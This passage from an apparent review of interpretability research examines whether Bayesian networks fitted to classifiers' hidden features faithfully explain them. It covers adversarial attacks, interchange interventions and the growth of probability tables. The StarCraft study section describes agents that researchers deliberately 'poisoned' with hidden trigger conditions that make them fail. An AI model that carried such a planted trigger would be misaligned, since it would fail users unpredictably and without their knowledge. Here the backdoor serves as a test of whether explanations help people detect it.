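With five features per layer, the Bayesian network comes within about one percentage point of the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. The results were weaker in experiments where every feature was a parent of the label. These experiments used a larger MNIST classifier and one for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and added two attacks, PGD and DeepFool.

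| Test images | Classifier | 6 features, 3 intervals | 9 features, 4 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.38% | 74.78% | 93.08% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 92.67% | 70.88% | 84.51% |
| MNIST, PGD | 91.87% | 72.17% | 87.32% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 89.39% | 69.08% | 87.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.04% | 39.59% | 63.02% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 22.02% | 23.87% | 30.50% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 19.80% | 28.47% | 39.07% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 22.95% | 29.14% | 40.25% |

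These figures measure accuracy, not agreement with the classifier. Alshareef filled the label node's table with the true labels of the training images and also scored the Bayesian network's predictions against true labels. For the best MNIST result, the distinction hardly matters. The classifier is wrong on 2.22% of the images and the Bayesian network on 2.33%, so they can disagree on at most 4.55%. For Fashion-MNIST, the limit is about 23%. On CIFAR-10, the largest network disagrees with the classifier on somewhere between 18% and 56% of the images. Filling the table with the classifier's labels and counting how often the network's predictions matched them would have measured agreement directly.

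The accuracy figures also test less of the Bayesian network than they seem to. The program first runs the classifier on the image, so every feature's value is given and the label's probability depends only on the label's own parents. All the other tables multiply the probability of every label by the same number, so they don't affect which label is most probable. With the deepest-layer wiring, replacing the arrows between the hidden layers with random ones would leave the accuracy unchanged. This agrees with an example in the thesis, where moving a feature of an earlier layer into a neighbouring interval changed no labels and the accuracy stayed at 73.9%.

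The near-match on MNIST therefore shows that five binned features from one late layer keep most of the information needed to classify a digit. This is a useful result, because compression and binning could easily have destroyed that information. But it is not evidence for the chain from early features to late ones. A test of the chain would give the Bayesian network only the features of the first modelled layer and have it infer the rest.

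Alshareef concludes that the Bayesian network is more robust to attack than the classifier. On attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, the largest Bayesian network is right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% to 23% for the classifier. On MNIST, the Bayesian network with the same connections is less accurate than the classifier under every attack, although its accuracy falls by less under PGD and DeepFool. The attacks were aimed at the classifier, not the Bayesian network. Alshareef argues that the intervals would make the Bayesian network hard to attack directly, but does not test this.

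This robustness would be useful if the Bayesian network were replacing the classifier, but it is a defect in an explanation, because a faithful surrogate should give the same wrong label when an attack fools the classifier. Under the PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the two models must disagree on at least 19% of the images. An engineer who used the Bayesian network to find out why the classifier failed on those images would be studying a model that did not fail in the same way.

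Researchers elsewhere commonly measure agreement directly. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) built a surrogate for language models that answer true-or-false questions, and it gave the same answer as LLaMA-13B in up to 97% of cases. They distinguish conventional surrogates, which only imitate a model's outputs, from structured surrogates, which should also approximate its internal organisation. Their surrogate is structured, but the 97% figure measures only how often its outputs match the model's.

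### Attacked images and the network's probabilities

A year before the thesis, Alshareef and colleagues used attacks to test Bayesian networks that had no label node. They extracted three features from each of three layers of an MNIST classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier, and fitted the Bayesian networks' probability tables to 20,000 training images. They then altered 10,000 validation images with each of six attacks and measured how much the Bayesian network's probabilities for the images changed.

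The probabilities moved noticeably under the attacks, except in some cases of the two by Carlini and Wagner. Three methods of extracting features gave much the same results, but the choice of intervals for the features mattered. On CIFAR-10, for example, one of the distance measures detected the shift when the features had five intervals of equal width.

The shift in probabilities shows that the features respond to the kinds of change that mislead the classifier. The paper does not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, so the features may respond just as strongly to harmless changes. The missed cases are more informative about fidelity. An attack that changes the classifier's answer but barely changes the probabilities has probably altered something the nine features leave out, or moved the features too little to cross an interval boundary. Two different lists of intervals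 can also have similar probabilities, so a small shift doesn't prove that the features stayed the same.

### Making the same change in both models

The theory of causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a simple model and a neural network to respond alike to interventions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies this theory to trained networks, treating both models as sets of variables, each with its own equation. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables correspond to separate parts of the network and matching interventions on the two models have matching effects.

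The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, which takes a feature's value from one input and puts it into the processing of another:

1. Run a "source" input through the neural network and record the value of the chosen feature.
2. Run a "base" input, but replace the feature's value with the recorded one and let the later layers compute the output.
3. Make the same replacement in the simple model and compare the two outputs.

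*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that researchers can work out the simple model's answer in advance but have to run the neural network to get the network's answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires interventions on the two models to have matching effects for every pair of base and source inputs. Real models seldom meet this condition, so Geiger and colleagues measure how close a simple model comes using interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions with matching results.

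A small example shows how a surrogate can pass the output test and fail this one. Imagine a classifier with three hidden features. One detects a head, one detects legs, and one detects a whole body by a separate route and is on only when the photograph shows both a head and legs. The later layers read the whole-body feature and ignore the other two. The surrogate has nodes only for the head and the legs, and its output is "pedestrian" when both are on. The two models give the same label to every photograph. Now someone swaps the value of the head feature:

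| Base photograph | Source photograph | Surrogate after the swap | Classifier after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs only | Head only | pedestrian | no pedestrian |
| Head and legs | Legs only | no pedestrian | pedestrian |

The surrogate is wrong both times, because switching the head feature has no effect on the real classifier. There are four kinds of photograph (neither part, head only, legs only, both), and so 16 pairs of base and source. The models agree on 12 of them, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 75%, but in those 12 pairs the swap changes neither model's output. In the other four, the surrogate wrongly predicts a change. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs where the surrogate predicts a change.

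Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory because trained neural networks are deterministic. A Bayesian network predicts probabilities, and no single swap can contradict a probability of 0.7, so it needs a slightly different test that compares averages. For example, one can zero the head feature in all the photographs and compare the share that the classifier labels "pedestrian" with the value of P(pedestrian | do(head off)) from the Bayesian network's tables.

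Harradon and colleagues could have done this by setting some photographs aside, since they already zeroed features at random to collect data for their tables. They list 14 features for one pedestrian classifier, so zeroing each one in 1,000 photographs would take 14,000 runs. Their random zeroing also gives some protection against the error in the example, because the label would stay the same when the program zeroed the head feature. Mixing zeroed and untouched runs in one table weakens that protection, and without a check on new photographs, nobody knows how much remains.

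Alshareef's thesis comes close to such a test. It shifts each feature of a Bayesian network into a neighbouring interval and counts how many labels change. In the MNIST network, one feature of the deepest layer accounts for 25% of all the changes and one feature of the shallowest layer for 7%. However, the thesis shifts features only within the Bayesian network and counts changes only in that network's labels. Because the features in this experiment are linear, one could convert a shifted score back into activations, run the classifier's remaining layers on them and check whether its labels change in the same proportions.

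The surrogate could also be trained to match the classifier under interventions. *CAuSE* (2025) describes a loss that measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of a classifier and its explainer after the same intervention on both. A surrogate trained this way would still need testing on interventions not used in training.

### When any model can be made to match

High interchange intervention accuracy can be misleading if researchers have too much freedom in choosing which part of the neural network corresponds to each variable. Concepts are often spread over many neurons, so researchers usually transform a layer's activations into new variables with a reversible function called an alignment map, swap some of those variables, and transform the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map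 can be arbitrarily complex, any neural network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions.

One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from its activations and convert them into whatever values the algorithm needs. If it does, the map has solved the task, and we learn nothing about the neural network from the match.

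The experiments showed the same problem in language models with random weights. When the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even though the models could not do the task. On a task of judging whether things are equal, the accuracy in untrained networks was over 80%. Restricting the maps to linear functions prevents such empty matches, but growing evidence suggests that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be allowed to be.

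This criticism applies less to these Bayesian networks than one might expect. PCA features are linear. Harradon and colleagues used nonlinear autoencoders, but trained them to preserve activations and outputs, not to make a particular graph pass an intervention test. The problem would arise if someone kept adjusting the autoencoders until the graph passed. A useful control would be to repeat the whole procedure on a classifier with random weights. If the graph still passed, the test would be too easy.

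### Causal Concept Graphs

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) proposes a measure called the Causal Fidelity Score and reports results that look strong. The score does not involve any intervention on the model that the graph is supposed to explain, so despite its name, it does not provide the intervention test missing from the work on image classifiers.

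The model is GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 layers. Averaging the activations of layer 12 over a prompt's tokens gives 1,024 numbers, which a sparse autoencoder turns into 256 features. Exactly 13 of these are active for any one prompt. The paper keeps the 64 features that are active most often and learns the arrows between them by continuous optimization. It credits the penalty against cycles to DAGMA, but its formula is the one from NOTEARS. It fits a separate graph for each of three sets of reasoning questions, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA, using 300 examples from each. The graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

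All 64 features come from the same layer, so the arrows between them cannot be steps in the model's computation.

The fitted graph is a linear model, C ≈ CW. Each row of C holds the feature values for one example, and W holds the weights of the arrows. To score feature i, the authors take the set D_i of features to which it has an arrow with a weight above 0.01. They set feature i to zero and calculate the average change in the predicted values of the features in D_i. This is the paper's equation 5:

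Δ_i = (1/|D_i|) Σ_{j in D_i} | [CW]_j with c_i = 0, minus the original [CW]_j |₁

The predicted values of feature j are a sum of terms c_k W_kj, one for each feature k. Setting c_i to zero removes the single term c_i W_ij and leaves the rest alone. The equation therefore simplifies to

Δ_i = |c_i|₁ × (average of W_ij over D_i)

where |c_i|₁ is the total activation of feature i over all the examples. If this total is 50 and the feature has two arrows with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the effect is 50 × 0.3 = 15.

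This formula uses only the recorded activations and the fitted weights. Meherab and colleagues do not change any activation in GPT-2 or run its later layers to see the effect. The same activations and weights would give the same score even if every arrow misrepresented GPT-2. The score measures how strong the arrows are inside the fitted model, not whether they are faithful to GPT-2.

The final score compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 features chosen at random:

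CFS = average over the 20 pairs of min(Δ_target / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10)

A score of 1 is meant to represent chance. The averages over the three datasets and five random seeds are:

| How the 20 target features are chosen | Causal Fidelity Score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the learned graph | 5.65 |
| Highest variance | 3.38 |
| Largest activations | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

The authors call the second method "ROME-style", after a technique for locating facts in language models, but acknowledge that it omits that technique's tracing procedure. They also fit and evaluate the graph on the same 300 examples per dataset.

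The comparison is biased in favour of the learned graph. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, so almost any target paired with it gets the maximum ratio of 10. Features picked for their many arrows never have an effect of zero. If half of the pairs reached the maximum and the others had an average ratio of only 1.3, the score would be 5.65.

Meherab and colleagues report that many ratios reach the cap for this reason, and conclude that 5.65 is a lower bound. Removing the cap would raise the score. They also suggest choosing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows, but this cleaner comparison could lower the score considerably. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the score of 1.03 for random targets. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows, about a quarter of the random pairs would reach the cap, which alone would make the random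 score about 2.5.

The differences between the methods are statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but this only means that repeating the same calculation would probably give similar results. A real test of the graph would be to set a feature to zero in the autoencoder's code, decode the result, and run layers 13 to 24 of GPT-2 on it. The graph would pass if zeroing its highly ranked features changed later activations or answers more than zeroing other active features did. Cho and colleagues' deletions in GPT-2 Small show that such experiments are practical.

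### Do the explanations help people?

User studies often ask participants how much they trust a system or how satisfied they are with an explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that such ratings may poorly predict how well people perform realistic tasks with the system's help. The studies by Charles River Analytics, where Harradon and colleagues worked, show why researchers need to measure both ratings and performance.

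The study closest to image classifiers is *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019), in which 22 participants worked with a pedestrian classifier. The interface combined a causal model of the classifier's output with a written narrative and other displays. The explanations increased trust and acceptance but did not make participants better at predicting what the system would do. Charles River Analytics' own account of the project, *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, mentions the gain in trust but not the result on prediction. More trust without better prediction is a doubtful benefit, since users may rely on the classifier more when it is wrong. Because the interface had several parts, the gain in trust cannot be credited to the causal model alone.

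*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) reports a study of 18 people and an agent that plays the video game Amidar. The interface, which did not use a Bayesian network, displayed how accurately the agent estimated its future score, how closely the current situation resembled its training, and some "what if" scenarios. On a five-point scale, average acceptance was 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without, a significant difference. Average trust was 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.058), although the abstract describes it as significant. Participants with explanations were only slightly better at predicting the agent's performance. They had also received about 15 minutes of training, compared with less than five for the others, which could have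 affected their ratings.

The best results come from the team's final study, which Druce and colleagues describe in their report on the DARPA programme. Participants defended a base in the strategy game StarCraft II and could hand one of their two groups of soldiers to an AI agent. The researchers had "poisoned" the agents to fail in about a third of the attack waves. One agent, for example, stopped fighting whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The team measured participants' scores and understanding when they played alone, with the agent before any explanation, and with the agent after explanations.

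Participants' understanding and scores both improved after the explanations, and the team found no significant improvement without them. Participants learned when to use the agent, and some lured enemies out of the quarter of the map where it would fail. This is evidence that the explanations were useful in practice and didn't just make a good impression. Practice may account for part of the gain, because the rounds after the explanations came last.

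The causal model in this study linked the agent's actions to variables that the researchers had defined, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen, rather than to hidden features. Druce and colleagues mention hidden-layer activations only as a possible future addition. According to XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the model was over 99% accurate on held-out data, so it did well on a test of outputs. The planted failures also followed short rules about the positions, health and numbers of units, which suited these variables, but a pedestrian classifier's failures might not follow such rules.

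The same team had earlier tried to explain an Amidar agent that seemed to dodge its enemies cleverly, but could not get sensible explanations. After much debugging, they found that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations. Its score collapsed when they removed enemies or moved the player, so there was no strategy to explain. Users might have liked a diagram of enemies and escape routes, but it would have misrepresented how the agent chose its moves.

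The reverse also happened in the StarCraft study, where some participants understood a correct explanation and still rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Others described the agent as scared or overwhelmed when it was following a simple rule, such as attacking the nearest enemy.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) describes a study in which 120 participants watched agents play StarCraft II. Explanations from a causal model did better than two alternatives on measures that included predicting the agent's behaviour. But the model approximates how actions affect the game, not how the agent's neural network reaches a decision.

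*CausalXRL* (2026) compares two ways of presenting such models. Participants rated a graph of the agent's overall behaviour 4.50 on average for helping them understand it, but 3.75 for being sufficient. Models of particular situations scored 4.63 for understanding and 4.38 for sufficiency. One participant accepted that the overall graph left out the effects of its arrows, because average effects can mislead, but thought that users might still want to know their general direction. The ranking of features by expected causal effect also leaves out this direction.

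Ratings like these do not show whether an explanation is true. A better test would be to give some users the fitted Bayesian network and others a version with shuffled probability tables, then ask both groups to predict the classifier's answers for altered photographs. If both groups trusted their networks equally, the ratings would reflect the presentation. If they also predicted equally well, the real network's probabilities would not be helping users predict the classifier's answers.

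## Why does high-dimensional data cause trouble, and what helps?

The Bayesian networks described so far are much smaller than the classifiers they explain. Harradon and colleagues list 14 features for a pedestrian classifier, and one of the networks in Alshareef's thesis has nine. Adding features would capture more of what a classifier does, but each parent added to a node multiplies the size of that node's probability table, and the number of images available to fill the table stays the same.

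### How fast the tables grow

Suppose a feature has p parents and every variable has m intervals. The feature's conditional probability table has one row for each combination of the parents' intervals, so there are m^p rows. Each row has m entries, one for each interval of the feature, so the table has m^(p+1) entries. Alshareef and colleagues give a toy example with three intervals and two parents, which needs 3³ = 27 entries. The last column below shows the 60,000 MNIST training images divided by the number of rows.

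| Intervals | Parents | Rows | Entries | Images per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 27 | 6,667 |
| 5 | 3 | 125 | 625 | 480 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 59 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 15,625 | 19 |
| 5 | 10 | 9,765,625 | 48,828,125 | 0.006 |

With five intervals, each extra parent makes the table five times as large. Finer intervals also make the table much larger when there are many parents. With ten parents, going from two intervals to three makes it about 86 times as large. These figures are for a single feature. If a layer has ten features, each with a table of the size in the last row, the layer needs 488 million entries.

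### Rows without images

Sixty thousand images can fill at most 60,000 of the 9.8 million rows, so at least 99.4% of the rows are empty. The true share is higher because many images fall into the same rows.

How much higher depends on the features. If the ten parents are independent and each has five equally common intervals, the images spread evenly and nearly every one has a row to itself. If the parents largely duplicate one another, the images fall into a few rows. Researchers usually want features that don't duplicate one another, and independent component analysis is designed to find them, but such features leave the most images alone in their rows.

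Smoothing fills the gaps by adding imaginary images to the counts. If a program adds one image for each of the five intervals, an empty row gives each interval a probability of 0.2. A row with one real image gives the observed interval (1 + 1)/(1 + 5) = 1/3 and the others 1/6 each, but five of the six images behind these estimates are imaginary. Questions about interventions are especially likely to depend on such rows, because switching off one feature and leaving the rest alone often creates a combination that few photographs show.

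Without smoothing, ordinary images can get a probability of zero. Suppose the feature's true probabilities in some row are 0.6 for one interval and 0.1 for each of the other four, and only one training image has reached this row. A second image in the row falls in the same interval as the first with probability 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. The other 60% of the time, the network assigns it probability zero and the outlier rule flags it.

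The share of new images that will land in rows with no training images is roughly equal to the share of training images that are alone in their row, a result known as the Good–Turing estimate. If 9,000 of the 60,000 training images are alone in their row, about 15% of new images will land in an empty row.

Berthier and colleagues suggest working backwards from a zero in a table to find a region of possible inputs that the training images do not cover. This is practical when the table has one or two zeros, but not when it has 48 million.

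More images would help, and they don't need labels, since the tables only record which intervals the features fall into. But it would take nearly a billion images to average 100 per row.

### Searching for graphs and calculating answers

If the arrows also have to come from the data, the number of possible graphs becomes a problem. *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives 25 graphs for three nodes, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would need 132 years to score every ten-node graph.

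There is probably no efficient method that finds high-scoring graphs in every case. Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also quickly solve a large family of other difficult problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The result holds even if each node may have at most three parents, and even if the program can consult an oracle that correctly answers every question about independence, so perfect data would not remove the difficulty.

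The order of a classifier's layers makes the search for a graph much easier. Suppose the ten nodes are five features in each of two layers, with arrows only from the first layer to the second. This allows 2²⁵ graphs, about 34 million, but a program doesn't have to check them all. The Bayesian information criterion is a sum of separate scores, one for each node, so the program can choose each feature's parents separately. Each of the five later features has 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of parents, so 160 calculations are enough to find the best graph. With 50 features per layer, each later feature has about 10¹⁵ possible sets, but limiting it to at most three parents leaves only 20,876.

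Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that calculating exact answers from a finished network is also NP-hard. A University of Illinois lecture explains the idea with a logic puzzle, deciding whether several statements of the form "X or Y or not Z" can all be true at once. In the network, one set of nodes represents the variables, a second set represents the statements, and further nodes combine the statements into a single node for the whole puzzle. The probability that this last node is true is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always calculate these probabilities quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

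The difficulty of inference in a Bayesian network depends on its treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables a program has to consider together. Treewidth is measured on the graph formed by drawing a line between every two parents of the same node and ignoring the directions of the arrows. The time taken by the standard method grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the size of the network. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proves that no method can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth efficiently, assuming a common conjecture about how long logic puzzles take to solve.

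Fully connected layers do badly by this measure. With ten features in each of three layers, those in the first layer share children, and so do those in the second, so the program must consider all 20 together. If each feature is divided into five intervals, the 20 features have 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion. With two intervals each, they have about a million, which an ordinary computer can handle.

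An estimate is often good enough and takes much less computation than an exact answer. To estimate P(pedestrian | do(head off)), a program fixes the head feature at "off", draws a value for every other node from its table, layer by layer, and records the output. After 10,000 repetitions, the typical sampling error is at most 0.005. Working backwards from an observation is harder because the program can use only the draws that match the observation. If the observed combination comes up once in 1,000 draws, only about ten of the 10,000 are usable.

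The shortage of images is therefore the more serious limit for these networks. The classifier's design supplies the directions of the arrows, and sampling can replace exact calculation for many queries. But when a row of a probability table has no images, samples from it reflect only the assumptions used to fill it.

### What a small network leaves out

Harradon and colleagues list two to four features at each level. If the network has no other features and each has two intervals, its tables contain only about 170 entries in total.

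The authors reached this size by discarding a lot of information. The features' numbers run up to 28, which suggests that at least some of the autoencoders produced 29 or more feature images before the authors dropped those that hardly varied. With 29 parents, a single table would have over a billion entries even with two intervals per feature. Averaging each feature image into one number shrank the table even more. If each of the four deepest features had been a 4 × 4 grid with a node for every cell, the output would have had 64 parents and a table with about 4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

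However, a network this small could have included some spatial detail. A head node could have had the values "absent", "mainly in the upper half" and "mainly in the lower half". If all four deepest features had three such values, the output's table would have grown from 32 entries to 162. A few thousand photographs could fill a table of that size reasonably well.

Harradon and colleagues hope to replace the grids with codes that leave out the image layout entirely. They expect this to greatly increase the number of arrows into each node, so they suggest structure learning as a later step. A better description of the features would make the table problem worse unless the program could also remove many of the arrows.

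Selecting features by variance can easily discard rare concepts. A yes-or-no feature that is on in a share q of photographs has a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a feature that is on in half of them but only about 0.001 for one that is on in one photograph in 1,000. A feature that detects wheelchairs might therefore fall below the selection threshold, even if it determines the label in every photograph where it is on.

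Coarse intervals can hide a rare concept even if its feature is kept. Suppose wheelchairs appear in 2% of photographs and always produce the highest values of the feature. If the feature's values are split into two equally common intervals, the upper one contains those 2% and another 48% with no wheelchair. Only one in 25 photographs in the upper interval would show a wheelchair, so readers could learn very little from the node about how the classifier treats wheelchairs.

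Sparse autoencoders have the opposite problem. They can keep rare and specific concepts, but only because their codes are so long. The one for GPT-2 Small described earlier has 24,576 features, and others have millions. If all 24,576 were yes-or-no parents of one node, the number of rows in that node's probability table would have 7,399 digits. Having few features active at once helps only a little. The autoencoder in the study of Causal Concept Graphs activates 13 of its 256 features for any one prompt, which still allows about 2.4 × 10²¹ combinations. A network with 14 nodes could include fewer than one in 1,700 of the GPT-2 Small features.

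### Limiting the number of parents

The simplest remedy is to limit each feature to a few parents, which Kwisthout and colleagues describe as the usual guideline for building Bayesian networks. If a feature has three parents, each divided into five intervals, there are an average of 480 MNIST images for each row of its probability table.

The amount of data can limit how many parents a feature has. For probability tables, the Bayesian information criterion usually applies a penalty for each free probability rather than each arrow. With 60,000 images, that penalty is ½ log 60,000, or about 5.5. A table with five intervals and six parents has 4 × 5⁶ = 62,500 free probabilities, because the fifth entry in each row follows from the other four, so the total penalty is about 5.7 per image. Even perfect prediction would improve the log-likelihood by at most log 5, about 1.6 per image, so giving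 a feature six parents always worsens its score. The penalty for five parents is about 1.15 per image, so five are possible if they predict the feature very well.

The limit makes the network leave out some real influences. If a head feature depends on eight earlier features and the limit is three, the network will wrongly predict that changing any of the other five has no direct effect on it. The network may also attribute the effects of omitted features to any of the three that tend to vary with them, just as the lighting's effect was attributed to the head feature in the street-photograph example.

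Limiting the number of parents per node also doesn't guarantee that exact calculation will be easy. The network for the logic puzzle needs at most three, yet it can represent puzzles that take a very long time to solve.

### Replacing tables with formulas

A formula can describe a feature's response to its parents with far fewer numbers. One common choice for yes-or-no features is the noisy-OR. Each parent that is on has its own chance of switching the feature on, independently of the others, and there is a small background chance that it switches on anyway. If qᵢ is the chance for parent i and q₀ the background chance,

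P(feature off | parents) = (1 − q₀) × ∏ (1 − qᵢ)

where the product covers the parents that are on. Suppose the background chance is 0.1, a round patch has a chance of 0.6 and a vertical edge has a chance of 0.5. With both present, a head feature is on with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.82. Ten parents need only 11 numbers, compared with 1,024 rows in a table.

The noisy-OR assumes that every parent makes a feature more likely, so it cannot represent a parent that suppresses the feature. This is a serious limitation because negative weights are common in neural classifiers. The noisy-OR also fails when a feature depends on two parents being present together. Suppose a round patch alone and a vertical edge alone each switch the head feature on with probability 0.1, and the background chance is zero. The formula gives 0.19 when both are present, even if the classifier's head feature is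 always on in that case.

Logistic regression can handle both cases. It multiplies each parent's value by a positive or negative weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. For a feature with five intervals and ten parents that also have five intervals each, a version of this model needs 164 weights, while a table needs 39 million free probabilities. The parents can also keep their original continuous values, which avoids losing information to binning.

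But logistic regression has difficulty when the effect of one parent reverses depending on another. For example, a feature that detects the border between two neighbouring patches of an image might be on when exactly one of them is bright. If all four combinations of bright and dark are equally common, the best logistic regression gives the feature a probability of 0.5 of being on in every case. A table with four rows would represent the rule perfectly.

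A small neural network in place of each table could learn this rule and much more complicated ones. A program could still estimate the effects of interventions by sampling, but a user could no longer see how one feature depends on another by looking up a row or reading a weight. In the extreme case, where the nodes are all the classifier's activations and the formulas are its own layers, the Bayesian network would be the classifier itself and would not help explain it.

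These formulas also give confident answers for combinations that appear in no image. A table at least has an empty row where data are missing, but with a formula, the program would have to count the images near each combination separately and show the user that count with the answer.

### One class or one input at a time

A Bayesian network can be built to explain just part of what a classifier does. The bird module of Qi and colleagues, for example, explains one species at a time with five features. If each feature had two intervals and the five were the only parents of a yes-or-no output, the output's probability table would have 64 entries. But 200 species need 200 separate explanations with 1,000 features in total, and nothing ensures that the "head" feature for one species means the same as the "head" feature for another. This makes it hard to explain why the classifier confuses two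 species.

A graph that explains a single input can be even smaller. Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2024), in *Explanation of Deep Learning Models via Logic Rules Enhanced by Embeddings Analysis*, mention gLIME, which adds a graph of relations between variables to LIME, a well-known method for explaining individual predictions. This helps because an engineer can create as much data as necessary by altering the input. If 13 features are active for a prompt, each can be zeroed or left alone, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations. The engineer could run them all, so the output's table would have no empty rows.

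Such a table is valid only for that one prompt. It also leaves out inactive features, although a feature's absence can be the whole explanation. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph "no pedestrian" because it detected no head, the table won't include the head feature.

### Choosing the variables first

Contreras and colleagues use a different method to choose a manageable set of variables before fitting a Bayesian network. Their classifier, a food recommender, predicts whether a user will like a recipe, given the user's profile, the recipe and the circumstances of the meal. They created synthetic data by simulating 500 users over 730 days and using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write 7,000 recipes.

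Most of the inputs are simple values such as calories, allergies or the time of day, but the ingredients are text. Five methods each convert the list of ingredients into a vector: two versions of Word2vec, Doc2vec, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERT. The classifier receives the whole vector. For the explanation, a clustering program sorts the vectors into clusters, and the cluster's number replaces the vector. Four of the five embeddings produced between four and six clusters, which matched the recipes' taste profiles. This is a drastic reduction, since each cluster covers more than 1,000 recipes on average.

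Next, a program called DEXiRE extracts if-then rules from the classifier's hidden layers. One rule predicts that a vegan user will like a recipe if it is neither sour nor umami, contains no gluten or wheat, has at most 558 kilocalories and meets several other conditions. The researchers then build a Bayesian network from the input features, the rules' predictions and the training data. They chose this order because the computation a probabilistic model needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the rules reduce that number.

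The rules agree closely with the classifier for four of the embeddings:

| Embedding | Accuracy of the classifier | Fidelity of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec (CBOW) | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Word2vec (skip-gram) | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| Doc2vec | 0.989 | 0.874 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| BERT | 0.992 | 0.984 |

The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that the classifier predicts "like" in about 70% of cases. A rule that always predicted "like" would have a fidelity of about 0.70, so 0.98 is a large improvement over that baseline.

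The paper attributes the low fidelity for Doc2vec to its vectors, which spread almost evenly and never formed clear clusters. But the spread of the results suggests that rule extraction probably worked almost as well as usual nine times and failed completely once. Each model was trained and tested on ten different splits of the data, and the fidelity for Doc2vec has a standard deviation of 0.309, compared with 0.001 for the others. Nine results of 0.971 and one of zero would give an average of 0.874 and a standard deviation of 0.307. The classifier itself was accurate with Doc2vec, so a user could not have told from its performance that the explanation might fail.

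None of these figures measure the Bayesian network. The paper describes a plan to evaluate the predictions of both the rules and the network, but it reports no accuracy or fidelity for the network. The network learns partly from the rules' predictions, so it can add its own errors to theirs. If the rules disagreed with the classifier in 2% of cases and the network disagreed with the rules in 5%, the network would disagree with the classifier in between 3% and 7% of cases.

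The paper instead shows what the network's explanations look like. For a given recommendation, a diagram shows the probability of each feature's value, given the other evidence and the decision. These probabilities don't measure how much each feature influenced the decision. In one example, a vegan user rejects a recipe with an umami taste. The diagram gives this taste a probability of about 2%, and only the rule shows that it was decisive.

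Contreras and colleagues use the network to supplement the rules, not replace them, because its tables still grow exponentially with the number of parents. They warn that its arrows may not reflect causal reasoning in the classifier. Harradon and colleagues wanted a chain from low-level features to concepts, which this network cannot show because it has no nodes for hidden features.

Because the data were synthetic, the rules could be checked against the process that generated the users' preferences, and the most common features in the rules closely matched that process. But the simulation leaves out influences such as stress and personal taste. Choosing a few variables is also easier when a few variables produced the data, which may not be true of street photographs.

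## How does this compare with building concepts into the classifier or tracing its computation?

A Bayesian network fitted after training may misdescribe the classifier, and there are two main ways to reduce that risk. Developers can build the concepts into a new classifier, usually by training it on labelled concepts, so that its predictions have to pass through them. Or researchers can trace an existing model's computation by measuring how strongly one feature inside the model affects another. Tracing leaves the model unchanged and has worked on much larger models, but the resulting graphs contain no probabilities.

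### Classifiers that predict through concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to predict a set of labelled concepts from the input, then a simpler second stage to predict the answer from those concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that uses the concepts "pedestrian present" and "danger in front" to decide whether to brake. A person who sees a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and let the model recompute the answer.

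The basic design predicts each concept separately, so correcting "pedestrian present" changes the decision to brake but does not update "danger in front", even if the pedestrian is the danger.

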